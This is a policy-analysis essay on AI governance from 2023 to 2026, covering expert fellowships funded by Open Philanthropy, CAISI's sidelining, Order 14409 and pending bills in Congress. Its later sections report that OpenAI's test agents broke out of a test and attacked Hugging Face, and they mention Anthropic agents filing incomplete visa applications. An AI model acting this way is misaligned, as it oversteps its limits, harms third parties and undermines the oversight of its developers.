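An AI bill would still have faced considerable obstacles. Republicans controlled the House, and McMorris Rodgers chaired a committee that the bill would probably have had to pass through. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law in 2022, despite general agreement that something should be done. Privacy was the most popular subject for AI legislation among the state legislators in the survey, with support from 61% of Republicans. AI companies also had far more at stake in frontier rules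 than most legislators did.

The answer depends on what the law would have contained. A short bill authorising US AISI to test models with their developers' consent would have been a mild measure, like those both parties had accepted in Idaho and Illinois. It could have passed, though Republicans' dislike of building up government expertise makes that less likely than not. A bill with the reporting duties of section 4.2 would probably have failed however well the experts had prepared, because it would have needed Republican votes for new obligations on a leading American industry, in an election year and without a disaster to justify them.

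Even if the short bill had passed, Congress could have given the office very little money. The British institute has had about eight times the American budget without a statute. Legal protection would have been most valuable for the compulsory reports, which Trump ended at once, but the law Congress was most likely to pass would mainly have protected voluntary testing, which survived anyway.

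## Did ties to one funder and to AI companies cost the experts credibility?

The founders of AI governance expected prepared experts to rely mainly on their credibility. These experts had few voters or campaign donors behind them, so their influence depended on officials trusting that they knew the subject and gave independent advice. In the autumn of 2023, shortly before the executive order and the Bletchley summit, Politico published two investigations that cast doubt on their independence.

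### Politico's two investigations

The American investigation concerned the Horizon Institute's fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary of its findings in Fortune, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had recently announced plans to license AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

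Politico inferred from these placements that a "powerful influence network" was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies, and many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. It was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which Matheny had used to bring Buchanan into the White House, also lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress.

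The placements are documented, but they are weak evidence of influence. A listed fellow might draft a senator's bill or mostly answer letters. If the fellows were steering Congress, they achieved little, since Schumer's forums led to no major AI law. Lazzaro also called the influence covert, which is too strong. Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' biographies and workplaces, though few voters would have known to look there.

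Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics about six weeks later in an interview with the Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Fellows' subjects included auditing AI tools for equity, and one fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get specific policy outcomes. That rule would stop a donor from buying support for a particular bill, but not from paying for fellows in the hope that Washington would take AI risk more seriously, which is closer to the critics' complaint.

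There were ties to AI companies too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor. He pointed out that some people who leave big AI companies are quite critical of them. That may be true, but a senator's office can't easily tell whether a former employee is one of those critics.

The title of the British investigation by Laurie Clarke, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, gives its conclusion. The Taskforce did recruit from the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Moskovitz. But almost none of the experts had arrived when the government announced the Taskforce, so the title describes the Taskforce's choice of what to study better than the government's decision to create it.

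Neither article stopped the policies. The criticism reached an informed audience but didn't keep politicians away from the summit. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill noted that critics disliked the summit's "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus", but he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written after the event, Gill counted the American vice president and the head of the European Commission among the guests Sunak had secured. He added that the summit would have seemed strange to anyone who didn't believe that technology companies rule the world.

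### Did extinction risk displace present harms?

Researchers who study the harms AI already does thought the experts had directed governments to the wrong problem, regardless of who funded them. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that fears of extinction became the main focus in 2023 and often overshadowed a long list of "material harms" from corporate control of AI. According to the paper, this drew attention away from passing new laws and from using existing ones to hold companies to account.

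Biden's executive order is the best place to check this for the United States. Four of its eight principles covered present harms (to workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy), and one covered safety.

However, counting principles is a crude measure, because the reporting rules for frontier developers were much more forceful than most of the order. Someone who wanted binding limits on biased hiring software could fairly say that the order created a legal duty to address extinction risk but offered only guidance on discrimination. The duty applied to very few companies, though.

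Congress also probably wouldn't have passed strong rules on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, since it had failed to pass even a privacy law before ChatGPT appeared. Regulators could still use existing law in 2023, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it investigated OpenAI.

In the United States, industry opposition seems a better explanation for the missing laws than competition between two groups of researchers, and AI Now Institute itself provides evidence for this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. A company that resists even a mild safety rule would probably have resisted a serious law on discrimination or market power.

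Some critics suspected that talk of extinction suited the AI companies, because it made their products sound powerful and put off regulation. That suspicion fits Meta less well than some other companies, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

The complaint is stronger in Britain, where the Taskforce had narrowed a broad mission to focus mainly on dangerous capabilities. The prepared experts had helped design an institute in which bias was a minor subject. That made the work on bias easy for Kyle to drop later, though the decision was his.

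### The charge that donors manufactured public fear

Opponents of regulation accused the network of trying to control the industry, whereas Politico's critics had feared that it would go too easy on the industry. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism and put the total at more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

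Both complaints could be true of the same policy. Requiring a licence for advanced AI might be a heavy burden on the whole industry and still help the largest companies, if no others could afford one. But most critics on each side thought the network was pushing for only one of these effects, and they disagreed about which.

Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that the funding was concentrated, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because groups can share a donor and still disagree about what to do. The totals depend heavily on what people count. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the total at $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), but that figure included money for left-of-centre political causes.

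Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. He took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. The gap can't show that, because the two countries also differ in their media, governments and recent economic growth. A fall in American trust after the spending would be better evidence, especially on the subjects the donors cared about.

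Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and is sympathetic to it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction, though he gave no figures. If he is right, any campaign to make Americans fear superhuman AI or forget about present harms had mostly failed.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared this view. The policies of 2023 partly support the view that Open Philanthropy wasn't running a takeover of the industry, since neither government gained the power to stop the release of an AI model. Still, some experts wanted more control than they got, and an opponent of regulation had good reason to object to Alstott's proposal to let assessors hold back unsafe models.

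Large technology companies also paid to be heard. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy spent on that year's fellowship. The comparison understates the experts' influence a little, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists have to visit. The companies' lobbying also covers far more than AI.

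Ted Cruz had attacked the experts' ties before the election, and those ties may have added to Republican hostility to Biden's order. But Trump did not cite who had paid Biden's advisers as a reason for replacing the order, and Republicans would probably have revoked it even if career civil servants had written all of it.

### Four days at CAISI

The clearest case of an expert losing a job over a tie to an AI company came in April 2026. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started work on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration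 for months.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times in June, also says that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the feud. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

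The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started and who made the decision, but they can be reconciled fairly easily, since a new director can start work before his paperwork is finished. The explanation about Anthropic is probably right. It comes from unnamed sources, but two newspapers reported it and it fits the timing.

The administration seems to have objected to Burns's connection to the one company the White House was quarrelling with, rather than to company experience in general. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and in the following weeks administration officials were discussing CAISI's future with OpenAI. This risk is hard for experts to prepare for. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them at an AI company, and nobody choosing an employer in 2021 could have known which company a president would dislike five years later.

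Two years earlier, hostile coverage of Paul Christiano had focused mostly on his beliefs. The Daily Beast emphasized his estimate of a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He became head of AI safety at US AISI anyway, because the Biden administration wanted someone with his knowledge and didn't regard his fears as disqualifying.

Burns's removal explains little of what happened to CAISI afterwards. Fall had no such problem, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting director.

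By then CAISI was losing influence inside the government. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. A national-security memo that month discussed AI threats without mentioning CAISI. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI still had no permanent head and that officials had asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office.

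This looks mostly like a struggle over who should control testing. OpenAI wanted the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, and described its testing as sophisticated. Because CAISI tests OpenAI's models, that praise could mean that the tests are good or that they are undemanding. But the security officials who sidelined CAISI were asking for more control over testing, and the reports don't suggest that they thought its scientists were incompetent or captured by a donor.

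### Would disclosure, other donors or more Republicans have helped?

Disclosure would have reduced some of the suspicion, particularly where money passed through intermediaries. Semafor gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a new think tank in 2023. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, another research group, which had received $2.7 million for AI governance from Open Philanthropy. A congressional aide who looked up the institute's funder would also have had to look up who funded Rethink Priorities to find the original donor.

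Disclosure doesn't resolve objections to the payment itself. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The same article describes one Horizon fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks may well have wanted the bill anyway, but arrangements like this leave doubt about whether a fellow influenced the policy.

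The think tank R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* advertises a programme taught from R Street's own perspective, which it calls a balanced way to "maximize innovation and safety". Congressional staff who attend therefore know roughly what viewpoint to expect. Horizon's claim to have no position is harder to check, because a fellowship can influence policy through its choice of fellows even if it doesn't tell them what to think.

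More donors would have made Horizon's independence easier to believe. By late 2023 it also had support from the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable, which uses tax filings, counts eleven funders and $30.1 million from 2022 to 2024, but three of those funders gave about 86% of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave 39%. The other two, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, mostly pass on other people's money, so the filings don't show who originally gave it. The couple's real share could be anywhere from 39% to about 86%.

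A group can avoid Open Philanthropy and still depend on one rich person. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Semafor that he was paying for the whole project himself. This may reassure people who distrust effective altruism, but not those who think private donors have too much say.

Horizon did better than CSET at working with both parties. By November 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Open Philanthropy supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank whose board Michael Kratsios joined before he became Trump's science adviser. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, also lists Kratsios as a Horizon board member, but this needs confirmation from a better source. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation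 for American Innovation exit grant* records a further $423,500 for the think tank. The name suggests that Open Philanthropy was ending its support for a group with unusually good Republican connections.

These connections didn't prevent Sacks's attack, and critics can treat Republican allies as part of the plot. The Bull Moose Project claimed that the network hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". People said much the same about Humans First, a campaign that grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and relaunched in 2026 as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally. Kremer denied taking any money from Moskovitz and said he had not given to the Center for several years. Suspicion about the group's origins evidently didn't deter the more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, who signed its letter in May asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful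 models before release.

There is little direct evidence of how far officials trust the experts. Offices continued to host Horizon fellows after Politico's report, but a fellow costs an office nothing, so accepting one is only a small sign of trust. Permanent job offers are a better sign because the office has to pay. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of Horizon, says many fellows receive them. These offers show that the people who worked with a fellow valued the work, but they are weaker evidence of what other officials think of the network.

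The public's view is even harder to establish. Sacks's poll was about AI, not the people advising governments on it, and most voters have probably never heard of Horizon or RAND's AI researchers. An attack on the network's funding can therefore damage the experts' credibility with politicians and journalists without changing public opinion.

The surest remedy for the conflict of interest would be for the government to pay for its own experts. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs permanent technical staff. Most of his fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, so hiring such experts would cost little by federal standards. The difficulty is political, since Republicans in the survey of state legislators were much less willing than Democrats to build up the government's own expertise in AI.

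## Was 2023 the crisis the plan was meant for?

ChatGPT alarmed people mainly because of what later models might do. By 2026 they had more evidence of what models could do. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first let only about 50 organisations use it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

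The break-in is closer to what the plan's founders had in mind. Ngo's examples of shocks that would make governments panic included security breaches. The break-in meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim and became public within days. It was far smaller than a financial crash or a pandemic. Still, if prepared experts do best when the danger is real, they should have had more influence in 2026 than in 2023, but in Washington they seem to have had less.

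### From Mythos to Order 14409

Biden signed his AI order eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe a confused spring in *The Next Mythos Moments*. Large companies that tried Mythos early warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure, and some officials then suggested that the government should license models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. People close to Silicon Valley objected, and the final order was voluntary. Phillips-Robins was in government during the first window, advising Biden's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, and commented on the second from a think tank.

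Under section 3 of the order, a developer may submit a new model for evaluation. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model's hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. If they do, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and lawyers writing on Mondaq called the cut the most significant change in the final version. Trump also ruled out using section 3 to justify compulsory licences.

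Less than two weeks later, officials banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. They lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Neither the British nor the American government had gained a power like this in 2023, and it was unclear what law allowed the restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that an arbitrary process with "unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority" is unlikely to make AI reliably safer.

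These reversals suggest that the White House had no plan it was ready to use, although plans existed. In 2023 Alstott had told the Senate how independent assessors could check AI models and hold back unsafe ones. Hassett instead used the drug regulator as his example, an idea that didn't require years of research on AI.

### Why the security agencies took over

Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity to design the testing scheme. NIST got only a consulting role, although AI benchmarks had traditionally been its job, as lawyers pointed out in the National Law Review. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws.

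This was a setback for CAISI, which had lost a new director in April after four days. Officials halted its public reports in June, and they also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI kept testing models for the government, but outside researchers can't check or build on secret results.

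The agencies finished their framework close to the order's 60-day deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The kind of danger probably explains much of the difference from 2023. Britain's taskforce started with almost no experts, so the outsiders it recruited had little competition. But the American government already employs many people who know how to break into computers, so officials could treat Mythos as a cybersecurity problem and hand it to agencies they trusted. Officials are more willing to act on a danger that has been demonstrated, but they can also see which existing agency should handle it.

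Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to contribute. Someone without a security clearance can't help set a classified threshold, however well they understand frontier models. This makes CSET's original plan of hiring former intelligence and defence officials look better than the career guides' plan of training newcomers.

The security agencies' involvement may also have narrowed the range of risks considered. The order's threshold concerns hacking ability alone, whereas Biden's order also named biological weapons and models that evade human control. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of an advocacy think tank, complains that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. Its author admits to a stake in the matter, but the Hugging Face attack supports the complaint, because OpenAI had told its agents to look for exploits inside a test and they went outside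 it. Officials would need more than a measure of hacking ability to learn whether a model will stay within the limits its developer sets.

### Advice that arrived after the framework

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington, published two proposals for improving Order 14409. Mingyan Liu, who wrote them, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for calling a model dangerous and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

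In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Liu first proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, under government contracts. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

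Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order contains no such criteria, although trusted partners get early access to models that could expose flaws in everyone else's software.

Both proposals build on an existing order, so officials could adopt them without waiting for Congress to create a new regulatory regime. Public funding for assessors would also address some of the complaints about experts who share a private donor. But Liu published the proposals four months after Trump signed the order and two months after the agencies finished the framework. Proposals for an assessor would probably have had more effect in May, when officials were still arguing over the draft. They can still influence the White House's new AI task force, which has to report in February.

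### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times names the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office as vice chairs. The members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

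None of these people built a career in AI governance research. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). AI safety researchers aren't on that list, though some could be consulted as a public interest group.

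The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to advise Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if they run from the charter's adoption.

Clayton has made incident reports a priority. One question in the charter is whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass a system's safeguards to the government. One of his examples is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026).

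Twenty-one months earlier, Trump had cancelled the reporting duties in Biden's order. Those duties covered training runs and safety tests, while Clayton is interested in what companies disclose after something goes wrong. But a government that collects either kind of report needs staff who can understand it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, objected that the Force had no durable strategy with authority from Congress, a weakness that Biden's order shared.

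On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor their models' safety. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

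Auditors, internal controls and board committees are familiar from corporate finance, and Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for governing AI. AI researchers also proposed outside audits in 2023, so it's hard to say whose idea this was. Prepared experts may benefit anyway, because companies with four weeks to find an auditor will probably consider groups that already know how to test models, and several of those groups are older than ChatGPT.

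### The midterms and two bills

In September 2026, informed people disagreed about whether Congress was ready to act. On the 9th, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the policy window was open and called for mandatory national safety rules. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

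The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

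No such figure existed in 2023, but this one is easy to overinterpret because the poll combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose over electricity prices or noise. Someone who voted against a data centre may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

Two bills would do the most for frontier safety. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its main requirements are risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on these subjects. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the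 end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give government far more power than it gained in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. In late November it was still in committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who will soon be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive.

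Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company does not offer to others. The sponsors either wrote it very fast or had most of it ready before they knew the details. Dafoe had warned of this kind of mismatch in texts written in advance.

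Either bill needs at least four Republican votes in the new Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Both bills also compete with other subjects for attention. A scandal over Nvidia's links to China took up much of November, and House leaders of both parties now support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had several chip bills to draw on, and Buchanan and Chhabra had worked on chip controls in the White House in 2022. The next federal AI law may therefore be about chip exports, a subject the network knows well, even though neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face attack put it on the agenda.

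### What 2026 took from 2023

If 2023 was a rehearsal, officials should have used its people, institutions and drafts in 2026. They used some of them:

| Left over from 2023–24 | What happened to it in 2026 | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, now under another name | It tested models for the government but lost the lead to the NSA and stopped publishing | Partly |
| Voluntary access to unreleased models | Trump made it federal policy for models with strong hacking abilities | Yes, with other agencies in charge |
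| The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations | It reappeared in a federal bill and a state bill | Yes, but only in drafts |
| Compulsory reports from developers | Trump had cancelled them, and Clayton is now considering reports on incidents | The general idea only |
| The companies' voluntary commitments | Six companies signed a new accord, with deadlines | Yes, in form |
| Independent testing groups | METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face attack | Yes |
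| Biden's AI officials | Phillips-Robins wrote from a think tank, and Chhabra worked at Anthropic | Not in government |
| UK AISI | It tested leading models and advised the prime minister | Yes |

METR is the clearest success. Then called ARC Evals, it helped the British taskforce in 2023, and some of the taskforce's first recruits came from Redwood. METR could count the messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other, so OpenAI presumably gave it access to the records. Few organisations could have done this work at a month's notice. In this case the expertise did survive between windows, because it was held in non-profits that did not depend on a president's support.

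The case of early access is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic had given American testers access to new models since August 2024, so the officials who wrote Order 14409 had a working arrangement to copy. But they could also have taken the idea from Anthropic's choice to give Mythos to a small group first. The Wall Street Journal notes that CAISI's relationships with the leading developers go back to the Biden administration. Those relationships probably made a voluntary scheme easier to imagine, even if CAISI didn't get to run it.

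The compute threshold has survived better than the rest of Biden's order, which Republicans revoked. The FRONTIER Act and a 2026 bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia both used the same figure. Fiefia's bill passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both bills may have taken the figure from California's SB 53, which also uses it, rather than directly from the order.

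Congress was better prepared than in 2023. Obernolte and Lieu, who lead the two bills, had run a House task force on AI in the previous Congress. In November a bipartisan group started an AI safety caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A few politicians have become fairly well informed about AI, although the career guides assumed they would remain generalists who relied on specialists. This may help outside experts, since someone in Congress will understand their advice.

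By early December 2026, the evidence that 2023 had been a rehearsal was mixed. Technical groups and parts of old policies proved useful, but the people who had advised the White House in 2023 had little visible influence on it in 2026. Some may have advised officials privately, and little evidence of that would be public so soon.

### How long should anyone prepare?

The American government has had two bursts of activity on AI since ChatGPT came out, and Congress may start a third in January. A student who began a six-year doctorate at ChatGPT's release would finish at the end of 2028, probably too late for all three.

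Brundage, who recommended building career capital in 2017, writes with much more urgency in 2026. He thinks the field lost a lot of time in 2025 and can now hope, at best, to address 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort that slower AI progress would have allowed (Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*). People who agree have less reason to start anything that takes years.

*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 LessWrong post, recommends preparation that takes weeks. Every AI organisation would write down the one to three crises it thinks most likely and the exact steps it would take in each, such as whom to call, and update the list twice a year. When the post's author asked people in the field for their plans, they described something like flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew. Some readers of an earlier version reportedly found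 this kind of planning very helpful during the response to the Hugging Face attack, though the post doesn't identify them or describe what they did.

The post also contains good evidence for long careers. Its examples of people who handled a crisis are Ben Bernanke, who had studied financial panics for years before 2008, and Anthony Fauci, who had worked on epidemics for decades before 2020. Neither could have got that knowledge from a checklist. But some responses to a crisis take years, and a newcomer could learn a lot in that time. One commenter lists the crash of 1929 among the shocks big enough to open the way for major policy, and notes that it came three and a half years before the New Deal.

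Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, instead looks for policy windows that can be predicted from the political calendar. He wrote in January that Congress would do little before the midterms, because Democrats could expect a better deal afterwards and wanted to campaign on the issue. The new Congress would feel pressure to pass something, but from about late 2027 presidential candidates would start using AI to stand out from their rivals, and compromise would become harder again. That leaves most of 2027 as the window for legislation.

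He was right that Congress would pass no major AI law before the elections. But he also expected little other policy action before then, and in June the White House issued an executive order and briefly banned a model. His method works better for Congress, which follows a known calendar, than for a president reacting to a new model.

Leicht doesn't expect the window to favour good policy. Lawmakers will bring their own priorities and trade them against each other, so a separate proposal on frontier safety could easily be dropped. He advises looking for "the best versions of bad ideas". A child safety bill, for instance, could include tests for whether a model deceives or flatters its users, which would also be useful for more dangerous systems. Finding such options takes someone who knows both the technology and the politics of child safety, and such people are hard to train in a few months.

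A person starting in December 2026 can compare the options with the calendar:

| Preparation | Finished by | What is happening then |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship | March 2027 | The new Congress is choosing its priorities |
| One-year placement | December 2027 | Leicht expects the window to be closing |
| Two years, about what Heim needed | December 2028 | A new president is about to take office |
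| Six-year doctorate | December 2032 | The next presidential term is about to begin |

The table undervalues the one-year placement, because a fellow in a congressional office can be useful from the first month. It also shows that longer preparation can be worse if it ends at the wrong time. Two years of preparation would miss Leicht's window but fit the change of president in January 2029 fairly well, when a new administration will have many posts to fill.

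The argument against long preparation is strongest for people choosing a degree now and much weaker for those with ten years of experience, who can adapt to each policy window as it comes. They still need to maintain contacts in both parties, because experience did not keep Biden's officials in government after he left. Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that the safety movement lacked political leverage, which another decade of study would do little to provide.

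Newcomers also face more competition than in 2017, when Brundage thought a shortage of talent might let them rise quickly. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 fellowships in AI safety policy (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). An employer with that many applications may well favour people with a doctorate or years in government, even if they would learn the job no faster than anyone else.
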